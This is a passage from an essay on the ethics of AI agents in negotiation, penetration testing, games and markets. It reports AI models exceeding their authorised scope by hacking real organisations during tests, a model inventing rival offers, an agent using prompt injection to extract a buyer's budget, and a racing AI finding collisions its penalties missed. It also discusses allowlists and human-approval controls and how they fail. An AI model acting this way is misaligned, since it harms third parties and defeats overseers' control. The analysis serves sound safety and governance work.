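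This does not show that the AI exploited them, because there was no human landlord for comparison, and people bargaining with each other also seem to do worse beyond three issues. Everyone used the display after practising without it, which may have made it look more helpful than it was. But if long agendas tire people and not software, such agendas favour the AI even when it does nothing improper. A contract for the $80,000 machine could easily cover price, delivery, installation, training, warranty, spare parts and payment dates.

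In other experiments, AI negotiators were mediocre. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models bargained over a house that the seller would sell for as little as $225,000 and the buyer would buy for up to $235,000. Human pairs usually settled in the middle. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, and several sellers revealed their lowest price early. When the researchers gave one side a stronger position, such as a good alternative offer, the models largely failed to use it.

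In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a game of trading coloured chips. The models made cautious offers that gave a lot away. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 per cent of the possible gains and groups of people 59 per cent. People and models never played each other, so the experiment can't show which would have done better in direct play.

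These results are a good reason not to assume that an AI is always the stronger side, but they are weak evidence about the best current systems, because the models were small or dated from 2024. They also suggest that a poor negotiator can still be dishonest. One model that Shah and colleagues tested invented an alternative offer in 7 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 3 per cent for people.

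### Loyalty to the client and fairness to the other side

A negotiator's loyalty determines how hard she should use her permissions, but it doesn't give her new ones. Even lawyers, whose duties to clients are unusually strong, must sometimes protect the other side. Under Rule 4.1, a lawyer whose silence would help her client commit fraud must disclose the material facts, unless her duty of confidentiality forbids it. She can usually avoid assisting the fraud by withdrawing. An AI whose client tells it to hide a dangerous fault in a machine should likewise refuse to continue. In less serious cases, how much weight fairness deserves depends on who is on the other side.

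**An AI against a consumer.** Suppose a car dealership uses an AI to sell to a man who buys a car once every eight years and needs one by Monday to get to work. He can't easily judge the price and will probably never learn whether he overpaid. The dealership sells fifty cars a week and can see exactly which tactics raise its profits. The conditions that support hard bargaining are almost all weak here, so fairness should usually take priority. The AI still works for the dealership, so it may refuse a discount and needn't mention that another dealer charges less.

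Some consumers negotiate well, and this one may already have three quotes. But the AI usually can't tell, and a mistake in the dealership's favour could cost him a month's savings, while a mistake in his favour costs the dealership a small part of its profit on one car among thousands.

The seller's AI may bargain hard with the buyer of the $80,000 machine, whose claim to protection is much weaker than the car buyer's. He bargains for a living, expects sellers to exaggerate, can ask other manufacturers for quotes, and works for a firm that could buy its own AI. But his experience is mostly with people. He knows roughly how much a skilled saleswoman can get out of him, but he may have no idea what an AI can do when it bargains over seven issues and replies instantly. The seller could easily make up for much of this inexperience by telling him that he is dealing with an AI, giving him a written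 comparison of each package, and letting him answer the next day.

**An AI against another AI.** If current systems have no interests of their own, deceiving the buyer's agent does not wrong it. The person who sent the agent bears the loss, as did the employees whom Haiku represented. Most people can't check whether their agent bargains as well as the other side's. A marketplace could help by testing the agents and publishing the results, or by offering both sides the same agent. AI agents that set prices for rival sellers could also harm customers who take no part in the bargaining.

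Bargaining between AIs also makes new kinds of trickery possible. Anthropic mentions *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a message so that an AI reading it does something its user never wanted. A seller's agent could use this to make a buyer's agent reveal its budget. The permission to bluff doesn't cover this, which is more like searching the buyer's briefcase while he is out of the room. Openly asking for the budget is fair, at least between professionals, because a competent agent can decline to answer.

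### A verdict for each permission

| Permission | Against a consumer | Against a professional | Against another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the lowest price | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Puffery | Keep only praise that nobody could take for a fact | Keep | Keep |
| Bluffing about the lowest price | Give up | Keep only if both sides have agreed to allow it | Keep only if both principals have agreed and the agents are well matched |
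| Silence about mistakes | Correct errors about the product, price or terms | Correct errors about what the contract contains | As for the person it represents; get a human to confirm any deal that plainly loses that person money |
| Using deadlines | Real deadlines only, with at least a night to decide | Real deadlines only, with time to consult colleagues | Real deadlines only, with time for any human approval |

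An AI negotiating for a seller may keep the lowest price secret in any setting, because refusing to answer deceives nobody. The buyer knows that the seller has a limit, and he can keep his own limit secret too. The AI should refuse in the same words every time. If it confirmed that $95,000 was the limit when that was true, but refused to answer when the seller would accept less, buyers would soon learn what a refusal meant.

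Puffery is a little riskier from an AI than from a person. Most people give little weight to a salesman's claim that a car is the best on the lot, but some may assume that software making the same claim has compared all the cars. The AI can call it a lovely car for a long drive, but it shouldn't claim to have driven one.

An AI should not bluff a consumer about its lowest price. The consumer may not know that bluffing is a convention in negotiations, may take the statement literally, and will rarely find out that it was false. A professional can agree to bluffing in advance, for example through a line in the invitation to bid stating that either side may misstate its limits. The professional should also know how well the AI performs, or its bluffs may cost more than he agreed to risk. Without such an agreement, the AI can still say, "My offer is $95,000", and refuse every request to go lower.

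The better an AI negotiator is at spotting the other side's mistakes, the less it should be allowed to stay silent about them. It should correct any buyer who misunderstands what the price includes. It need not correct a professional who wrongly expects steel prices to rise, because forecasting them is part of his job. The hardest cases involve malfunctioning agents. If a buyer's AI accepts a contract that is certain to lose money, its error is much like the ignorance of arithmetic in the old English cases, and the seller's AI should ask for a human to confirm the deal. The seller loses a windfall, but she had no fair claim to it, and a court might have undone the contract anyway.

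Deadlines call for the most practical changes. An AI may tell a customer that the seller's offer ends on Friday if that is true. It may also keep quiet about the seller's need to sell by Thursday. It shouldn't invent a rival buyer, or give a consumer ten minutes to accept an offer that the dealership would gladly repeat tomorrow. Fleming's warning signs would make a good checklist for the software. If a customer is bargaining at 1 a.m. and mentions that he has just lost his job, the AI can save the offer and invite him to come back after he has slept.

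### What restraint costs the client

The obvious objection is that an AI bound by these limits gives clients less than they pay for. Human agents would still be free to bluff, and so would the buyer, who might falsely claim he can't pay more than $85,000. A seller might reasonably wonder why she should buy an agent less loyal than the saleswoman it replaces.

Banning an AI negotiator from bluffing probably costs the client less than it seems, because the AI can still bargain firmly without lying. In an invented example, an AI seller asks $95,000 and refuses to discuss its limit. Half the buyers eventually pay, and the other half hold out until it accepts $85,000, so the average price is $90,000. If falsely saying "I can't go lower" persuades 60 per cent to pay the full price, the average rises to $91,000. The ban then costs the client $1,000 a sale, rather than the full $10,000 difference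 between the two prices.

The ban on bluffing costs the client more when the AI is more convincing. If its bluff worked on 90 per cent of buyers, the average price would be $94,000, and the client would lose $4,000 a sale by giving it up. All of that $4,000 would come from buyers who had believed something false, so the client's objection to the ban grows only as fast as the buyers' objection to being deceived.

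Honesty can also be worth money. Suppose the seller really can't accept less than $80,000 and the buyer is offering $78,000, although he would pay $82,000 if he had to. A human agent who says that $80,000 is her limit sounds the same as one who is bluffing, and the sale may fail. If buyers knew that an AI never lied about its limit, it could save the sale by stating it. But it would then be revealing its limit in some negotiations and not in others, so buyers could learn something from its refusals, and the client couldn't have an agent that was both credible and completely secretive.

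A restrained agent is most disadvantaged when its competitors have no limits. If one dealership's AI is honest and the dealership across the road lets its AI bluff, the honest dealership may lose profits until customers learn the difference, which they may never do. A ban on bluffing would therefore work best if it applied to every dealer.

The objection is strongest when the AI works for the weaker side. A shopper's AI negotiating with a car dealership is dealing with a professional, so under the general rule it could bluff only by agreement, while the dealership's salesmen bluffed freely. An exception seems justified here because the dealership knows the convention and sells fifty cars a week, so it would soon notice if shoppers' AIs were pushing its prices down. It could then buy a better AI, or offer to stop bluffing if the shoppers' AIs do the same.

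## What an AI penetration tester may do

Companies that hire a penetration tester nearly always give written permission, because the same work without permission is a crime. A professional buyer can also agree to be bluffed, but few companies put that agreement in writing.

Suppose an online pharmacy with 400,000 customers wants to know whether a criminal could read their prescriptions. Every spring it has hired the same two people to test its systems for ten working days. This year a supplier offers an AI that can do the work over a weekend for much less money. Several clauses in last year's agreement worked only because two people with limited time were following them, so the pharmacy would need to change more than the testers' names before using it for the AI.

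### What the authorisation does

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both make it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, and good intentions are usually no defence. The owner's permission makes the same acts lawful.

However, an owner can authorise attacks only on what she owns. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its buildings as well as its computers. A county sheriff arrested two of the testers inside a courthouse at night. The county owned the building, and the sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors charged both men with burglary and took months to drop the case.

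The *rules of engagement* are a written agreement on what a tester may touch, when, by what means, and when to stop. They exist partly to prevent such misunderstandings. Two documents have shaped how people write them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) includes a template and explains that rules of engagement let testers carry out the agreed activities without asking permission each time. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), written by practitioners, gives more practical advice on what to settle before a test begins.

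### The clauses of an ordinary agreement

The client first sets the *scope* by listing the systems the tester may attack and those she must leave alone. The pharmacy permits attacks on its website, customer database and office network, but not on the courier firm's booking system. PTES advises getting separate permission from any outside company that hosts the client's systems.

SP 800-115 suggests that testing outside the busiest times can reduce disruption, and PTES calls for agreed start and end dates. The pharmacy lets its testers work from 6 p.m. to midnight.

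The clause on *permitted methods* limits the techniques testers may use. For example, it may allow them to send staff deceptive emails but forbid anything intended to make a system unavailable. The clause on *data handling* covers what they may copy as proof, how they store it and when they destroy it. The pharmacy allows them to copy "a small sample" of records.

*Contacts* are the people each side can phone at any hour. For the last clause, *stopping*, SP 800-115 calls for criteria for halting a test and a plan in case the testing damages something or a real attacker appears during it.

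### Where the clauses rely on human pace and judgement

Because no list of systems is complete, a tester may find a forgotten server that carries the pharmacy's logo but isn't listed in the agreement. A human tester will probably call her contact, because attacking somebody else's machine could end her career or give her a criminal record. An AI faces neither penalty, and it could break into the server before anyone could answer a call about it.

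Connected systems cause a similar problem. A report by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes an exercise by a red team, a group of testers who imitate real attackers. The team compromised an organisation, found that it had trust relationships with several outside partners, and was able to move into one partner's systems. Defenders did not detect the team during the first phase. A client's permission does not by itself cover its partners, so somebody has to notice where the client's systems end. A human tester has hours to notice the boundary, while software can cross it in one of several thousand steps.

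Testing fragile equipment requires a different kind of judgement. The pharmacy's dispensing machine runs on an old controller that stops if it receives unexpected traffic. An experienced tester who sees a machine respond slowly will leave it alone and ask what it does. She also works on only one or two systems at a time, so if she breaks something, she can usually tell what it was.

The data clause relies on human limits more than it appears to. Two people working six hours a night for ten nights have 120 hours between them, and they need that time to find flaws. Neither would spend it reading 400,000 prescriptions, so nobody had to define "a small sample".

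### What the strongest models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently measured how large this gap may be. It built Zero Energy, a simulated network of an invented research company, and gave three OpenAI models the goal of taking control of part of it without human help. The designers of earlier AISI networks had deliberately included a weak route, but this network had none put there on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models in its title succeeded in every run they completed.

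| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months AISI had spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has published a time for human experts on the same network.

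*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with hacking for the test. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI defenders were responding to alarms, and the testers had disabled one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords.

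These conditions matter less for a hired tester than for a criminal. Clients often give a tester a foothold inside the network to save time, which is roughly what the setup error did. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI also offers approved security users a version with fewer refusals, under monitoring, so a professional tester may get closer to the performance AISI measured than the public will. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection by an alert security team. AISI regards the result as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

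The models' methods also complicate the rules of engagement. AISI found that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier networks. A clause that forbids particular methods relies on the client being able to name the dangerous ones in advance. An AI that invents methods could obey every prohibition and still do something neither side had considered.

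### OWASP's rules for autonomous testers

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has written a standard for systems that do penetration testing with little or no human direction. The Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (version 0.1.0, April 2026) covers how to keep such a system within its limits and leaves testing methods to PTES and similar guides.

The standard has 173 requirements in three cumulative tiers. Tier 1 has 72 and is meant to ensure the system stays in scope, stops immediately on command and leaves a record. Tier 2 adds 85, mainly so that outsiders can verify what happened. Tier 3 adds 16 for critical infrastructure and systems that run with the most autonomy.

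Five of the requirements listed by OWASP bear directly on the clauses that relied on human judgement.

An AI penetration tester must check each action against the list of systems it is allowed to test, whereas a human tester reads the list at the start and remembers it. If the AI finds a link from the pharmacy's database to the courier's booking system, which isn't on the list, the check should stop the AI before it connects.

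*Rate limits.* Tier 1 requires limits on how fast the system acts and how much traffic it sends. Tier 2 adds controls tied to the effect on live systems, including slowing down when those systems are under strain. This automates what the experienced tester did when a machine began to respond slowly.

If the AI isn't confident that something is in scope, it must refer the question to a person. This rule covers the forgotten server only if the AI recognises that it should be unsure.

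An AI penetration tester must wait for a human decision before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting a record or changing a password that nobody can restore. Under a separate requirement, the system must fall back on whatever is safe if nobody replies in time.

An allowlist names the actions a system may take and blocks everything else. A separate program that the model can't alter checks each action the model proposes, then allows or blocks it. This guards against methods the model invents, because an action that nobody thought of isn't on the list.

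There is good reason to put the list outside the model, since a written instruction to stay within bounds evidently isn't enough. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) mentions that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in which its Claude models hacked real organisations during the company's own tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) reports that independent tests found that GPT-6 Astra also exceeded its scope.

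An allowlist doesn't adapt to context, though. Reading a file may be harmless on the website and dangerous on the dispensing controller, so the list has to name combinations of actions and systems, and someone who knows the systems well has to write it. Requiring human decisions can also fail when there are too many requests. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions an hour and refers 2 per cent of them to a person. She gets 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes, which she can handle. With ten copies running, she gets one every 18 seconds and will soon approve them without reading them. OWASP addresses this kind of fatigue, but only as a recommendation. The pharmacy would do better to limit the number of copies to what one supervisor can follow.

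The requirement specifically about movement between connected systems and the safeguards for live databases are both in Tier 2, so a supplier could truthfully tell the pharmacy that it meets Tier 1 without having either. One Tier 3 recommendation covers systems that adjust their own scope as they discover new targets, which the pharmacy has no reason to allow.

### Who checks that testers follow the rules

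OWASP has no certification body, and a supplier may assess its own product. OWASP still lists the standard as an incubator project at version 0.1.0. For now, the standard is more useful as a list of questions to ask a supplier than as proof that a product is safe.

In July 2026 CREST, an industry body that accredits security testing firms, added an optional module for firms that use AI in penetration testing. CREST says the module is meant to assure that AI use is "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised". Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that firms must undergo an independent assessment, and that CREST can act against them through its existing complaints and disciplinary process. Because a firm can lose its accreditation, the module restores some of the deterrent that is lost when the tester is an AI with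 no career to protect. No firm had yet qualified when the module opened.

In CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, a survey published in March 2026, 47 per cent of organisations said they used AI for reporting and 44 per cent for scanning, but only 9 per cent used autonomous testing. The share using autonomous testing may already be higher, because the survey predates the models that beat Zero Energy. For now, though, most clients have to decide how much a human tester may delegate to AI, and only a minority have to decide whether to replace the tester.

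### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

Some companies authorise testing without hiring anyone. Under a vulnerability disclosure programme, a company publishes rules and invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them. If the company pays for what they find, the programme is usually called a bug-bounty programme. The rules have to cover strangers whose methods and pace the company doesn't know.

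In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to Chowdhary, the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral wrote in a draft report that they reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said this did not include customers' conversations with Claude or Anthropic's source code or models.

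Cathedral worked under Anthropic's disclosure programme and says it kept access to data to the absolute minimum. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the implications for national security and didn't disclose all of its testing. Anthropic also says it had detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules.

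Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute shows where an open invitation is weakest. "The minimum necessary" means little without a number. A person who opens one salary record to prove a flaw has a clear stopping point, but several agents pursuing different leads at once may each open a record before any of them reports. The invitation also probably can't cover everything an agent reaches, because software a company rents may run on the supplier's machines.

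Of the problems Anthropic complained about, undisclosed testing is the easiest to prevent. OWASP's Tier 1 requires a log that reveals any later tampering. If a programme required AI testers to keep one and hand it over with their report, both sides could check what the agents had accessed. A company could also ask people who use autonomous agents to register first, state how many copies they will run and wait for a named contact. This would slow honest researchers down, but a day's wait matters little when the test itself takes less than 12 hours.

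### Disclosure deadlines and the PHP case

A tester often finds a flaw in software that her client didn't write. She customarily tells its maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before she publishes. Many researchers set a fixed deadline for publication because some companies would otherwise ignore reports for years. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days and then publishes even if the maintainers have done nothing.

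PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, shows why pressure can be useful. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), a 2024 audit found early signs of a serious memory problem, but the maintainers left it unfixed because nobody could show how an attacker would use it. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to use it to take over web servers. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that they did this through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models.

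A small group then kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix, which changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The largest hosting companies received the fix before its public release on 21 October. The day before the release, identifying numbers for the flaws appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its working attack. The security firm Chainguard then released software containing the fix six hours early and said it was already seeing attempts to exploit the flaws.

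*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before those leaks, so the leaks can't explain them. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) suggests that some skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Widespread activity followed soon after the release, but Whittaker reports no initial wave of mass break-ins. He thinks the secrecy largely worked, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit.

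The maintainers would have met a 90-day deadline with perhaps two weeks to spare, but attackers still exploited the flaw before it was fixed. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, suggests that this is now common. It cites a Google estimate that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and now typically start seven days before a fix exists. Large organisations usually need another 30 to 60 days to install the fix.

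A fixed disclosure deadline, such as 90 days, assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime and that the maintainer can deal with reports as they arrive. AI weakens both assumptions. Ninety days is too long if a rival's AI can find the same flaw next week, but too short if one tester's AI can report hundreds of flaws in a day.

Invented figures can illustrate the second problem. A volunteer project can fix two serious flaws a week, or about 26 in 90 days. If an AI tester reports 200 on the same morning and keeps to the 90-day deadline, it will publish about 174 unfixed flaws. Real projects are already struggling. CERT-EU notes that the project behind the widely used tool cURL closed its bug-bounty programme in January 2026, and that the platform HackerOne suspended one of its own programmes in April because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the people who handle them. The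 PHP Foundation has told reporters that it receives more bug reports than before but has about the same number of contributors.

The fixed deadline therefore probably still works for a single serious flaw, as the longest a maintainer may take, with an earlier date if anyone sees an attack. It doesn't work for large batches. An operator whose AI finds hundreds of flaws should agree with the maintainer on a manageable number of reports per week, send the worst first, and start each deadline when it delivers the report. The drawback is that the maintainer doesn't know about the flaws still waiting to be reported, and someone else may find them.

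Testers can reduce the wait by sending a fix with each report. CERT-EU's experimental system drafts one for every flaw it confirms. But CERT-EU warns that AI-written fixes can introduce new faults, so people have to review and test them. It also wants a human to take part in decisions about exploitation and disclosure, which seems right when publishing a flaw too soon could expose millions of websites.

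### The pharmacy's agreement, clause by clause

| Clause | Verdict | What the new agreement should say |
|---|---|---|
| Listed systems | Keep | The AI may look for flaws in each listed system and prove them; a separate program checks every action against the list |
| Unlisted or connected systems | Hand to a human | The AI stops at the boundary; a person finds out who owns the system and asks them |
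| Hours | Narrow | The AI works only while its supervisor and a pharmacy engineer are both on duty |
| Methods | Narrow | An allowlist for each system, one speed limit for all copies together, and no contact with the dispensing machine |
| Deceiving staff | Hand to a human | A person approves every message and decides who receives it |
| Data | Narrow | Invented customer records as proof wherever possible; otherwise one real record for each flaw |
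| Contacts | Keep | A named person on each side; no reply means no |
| Stopping | Narrow | Automatic halt if a system slows or fails; the pharmacy has its own off switch; a person decides when to resume |
| Flaws in other firms' software | Hand to a human | A person decides whom to tell and when |

The AI keeps the central permission, which is to break into the pharmacy's own systems. The pharmacy is paying for the AI's greater skill, and the person who bears most of the risk has consented. The pharmacy may also give the AI more permission than the human testers had. Two people could test the website only once a year, but an AI could test it after every change and find new flaws sooner.

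The clause on hours reverses the usual advice to test in the evening, when fewer customers are using the site. An AI can do as much damage in minutes as a person could in a night, so it matters more that someone who can repair it is awake. Early evening might meet both needs.

The old data clause let the testers copy a small sample of prescriptions. The pharmacy can instead plant some invented customers in its database. If the AI can read their records, it can read everyone's, so by the necessity test there is no reason to open real ones. Opening real prescriptions also carries a risk that didn't arise with human testers, because the text an AI reads may pass through the servers of the company that provides the model. The agreement should specify which company that is, how long it keeps the data and whether it may train on them.

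The permission to deceive staff changes most. The pharmacy may consent to a test of its systems, but the employee who hands over her password has usually agreed only to a line in her contract. A human tester might send one plausible email to fifty people, while an AI could write each of them a different one, based on what it had found about their work and families, and answer their doubts within seconds. Since AI can out-persuade experts in conversation, nearly everyone might fail such a test, and the pharmacy would learn little about who needs training. A person should approve the messages and rule out any about illness, family or dismissal. The report shouldn't name those who were fooled.

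The dispensing machine is off limits because a fault there could delay someone's medicine. The tester can examine a spare controller in a workshop, or a human specialist can inspect the live one by hand. AISI took a similar approach when it used AI to test its own research platform. It ran the test on a staging deployment, a separate installation used for trying things out, and still found real problems, including an error in its cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

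### Attackers who accept no limits

A criminal who wants the pharmacy's prescriptions won't respect its office hours or stop at the courier's booking system. He may use a model as good as the tester's, with no allowlist and no one to ask. CERT-EU makes the related point that defenders have to check everything their AI finds, while an attacker needs only one method that works. A test in which the AI keeps to the rules could therefore leave the pharmacy thinking it is safer than it is.

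This objection is serious, and it is right that if the AI finds no way in under these rules, the pharmacy has learned only that it resists an attacker who follows them. But every penetration test has limits. The human testers stopped at midnight and went home after ten days, so a clean result from them would also have shown only that the pharmacy resists an attacker who keeps to their limits.

The pharmacy also loses little information under most of the proposed limits. The AI can still prove the flaw by reading one invented record. If it has to stop where the pharmacy's network meets the courier's, it can still report that the connection is open. The pharmacy can assume that an employee will eventually fall for a deceptive email, and give the AI an ordinary employee's account to see how far an intruder could get from there. This test is often more informative than finding out which employee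 would have been fooled.

The speed limit prevents the test from showing whether the pharmacy's engineers would notice a full-speed attack in time, since that depends on how fast the attack moves. To find out, the pharmacy could run a short test at full speed on a copy of its systems, with its real engineers responding to the alarms. Some doubt would remain because a copy is never quite the same as the original. AISI's network, for example, had no real users.

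The supplier can make that doubt clear in its report. The allowlist program already records every action it refuses, so the supplier could add a page listing what the AI tried to do, which rule stopped it and what an attacker might have gained. The pharmacy can then decide whether to test any of those steps another way, without risking the prescriptions of customers who never signed the agreement.

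## What an AI competitor may do in games and markets

The pharmacy agreed in writing to let someone attack it, but shops take each other's customers without asking permission. If a better-run rival drives a shopkeeper out of business, most people think he has no complaint. Competitors have this freedom largely because their contests benefit other people, such as customers or spectators. Whether an AI may use an advantage over its rivals therefore depends on what the contest is for.

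### What a game is meant to test

The purpose of a game is usually clear. A motorcycle would win any marathon, but organisers exclude it because the race tests who runs best. People don't consider it cheating when a chess program calculates further ahead than its opponent, because calculation is much of what chess tests.

StarCraft II, in which players build bases and armies in real time, tests planning, attention and quick fingers. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. When DeepMind released the games a month later, many viewers complained that AlphaStar had won through superhuman speed. AlphaStar looked slower than Komincz on the usual measure, actions per minute, averaging 180 to his 270 in their second game.

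Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, explains why the average action rates were misleading. Komincz reached his highest rate early on, by switching repeatedly between his workers and a building, which achieved very little. AlphaStar's bursts came in combat, where it reached nearly 500 or more precise actions a minute in every game it won against him. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded about 450.

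DeepMind tightened the limits on the later version of AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). This version could perform at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It had to move a camera around the map, as people do, whereas the version that beat the professionals could see the whole map at once. The game's designers had assumed human limits, and Vinyals and colleagues thought that removing them would change the nature of the game. The restricted AlphaStar still placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

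The limits seem to have preserved a contest of strategy, though the evidence is imperfect. Wünsch said the new version felt "very fair" and did not always keep up when he did several things at once, but he had advised the researchers and was a co-author. AlphaStar's peak action rates were lower than people's, but so were those of the version people had complained about. A training experiment provides better evidence. Versions with a much tighter cap played worse, as expected, but so did versions with a looser one. The researchers suggest that a looser cap led the program to perfect small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

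Racing needs a different kind of limit, because a driver can win by pushing others off the track. Gran Turismo Sophy is Sony's AI driver for a realistic racing game. Human judges (stewards) penalise bad driving under rules that are deliberately loose, since some contact is normal. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), Sophy was still ramming opponents out of the way about a week before its first event, and testers warned that stewards would disqualify it.

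The researchers first penalised Sophy for any collision, even one that another driver caused, and it became too cautious around other cars. When they made that penalty very large, Sophy pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round alone. They then tried penalising it only for collisions it caused, but it kept finding ways to hit other drivers that the penalties did not cover. In the last week before the event, they settled on a small penalty for every collision, whoever was to blame, and larger ones for clearly bad driving.

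*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that four copies of the AI Sophy lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, and won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In July, the copies received two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans one penalty. In the longest October race, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans one penalty and two warnings. Sophy appears to have raced about as cleanly as the humans, or slightly less so, although these numbers are very small.

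The penalties kept the race one that people could reasonably take part in, but Sophy still had an advantage. It could judge when to brake more precisely than a person, though it could not brake any harder. Nobody asked it to give up that precision, because races are supposed to reward precise driving.

Sophy's training also showed that a very capable competitor has to allow for people's ordinary mistakes. Racing only against copies of itself prepared it poorly for human drivers, who may brake a fraction of a second early at a difficult corner. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained it against a mixture of opponents, including slower ones.

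### The special responsibility of dominant firms

Markets have no stewards watching every move. The law normally lets a firm take all the customers it can, but European law is stricter with dominant firms. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Michelin v Commission* (1983). Michelin's Dutch subsidiary sold more than half of the replacement tyres for lorries and buses in the Netherlands, and gave dealers a discount that depended partly on reaching a yearly sales target.

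A hypothetical example shows why this troubled the judges. Suppose a dealer gets back 2 per cent of his year's spending if he buys €500,000 of Michelin tyres, and by December he has bought €490,000. Another €10,000 of tyres would earn him a €10,000 rebate, so they are in effect free, and a rival would have to give its tyres away to win that order.

A small manufacturer could offer the same discount and do no harm, because dealers could easily ignore it, but few dealers could manage without Michelin. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General VerLoren van Themaat* (1983), which advised the court, observed that the discount's power to tie dealers depended directly on the market shares of Michelin and its competitors. The judges held that a dominant firm has a *special responsibility* not to let its conduct impair genuine competition, however it became dominant.

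This responsibility comes from market power rather than skill. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) confirm that a firm may lawfully become dominant through its own "skills and abilities". Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) adds that dominance is generally unlikely below a market share of 40 per cent, though the Commission does not rule it out.

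A bicycle shop with the best AI in Europe and 1 per cent of sales therefore keeps an ordinary competitor's freedom, while a dominant retailer with a mediocre AI does not. This seems right, because requiring every highly capable AI to hold back would hurt small firms that might use one to challenge a large firm, and would protect the large firm from competition.

The doctrine fits less well when hundreds of small shops use the same AI. No shop is dominant, but the AI's supplier may influence most of the prices in the market. The Commission's guidelines also cover *collective dominance*, where several firms coordinate without an agreement. To do this, the firms must be able to reach common terms, check that the others keep to them and deter anyone who doesn't. Outsiders must also be unable to disrupt the arrangement. Software that reads every competitor's price each minute makes the checking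 much easier.

Alden Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the guidelines leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. That uncertainty is a problem for a firm whose AI changes thousands of prices a day, because lawyers can't review each change. Such a firm would do better to turn its duty into limits the software can check, such as a lowest permitted price.

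### Races won by millionths of a second

Stock exchanges have dealt with superhuman speed for longer than most markets. Suppose a trader offers to sell shares at £10.00, and news arrives that makes them worth £10.01. Her computer sends a cancellation while other traders' computers send orders to buy at the old price. Profiting from out-of-date offers by being faster is called *latency arbitrage*, and the trader who does it may have no information that the others lack.

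*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange. The messages include failed attempts, so they show who lost as well as who won. The paper found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and together they accounted for about 20 per cent of trading volume.

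Each race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage acts like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Eliminating it would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent, and it is worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. Traders who post offers allow for their losses in these races when they set prices, so ordinary investors pay for them.

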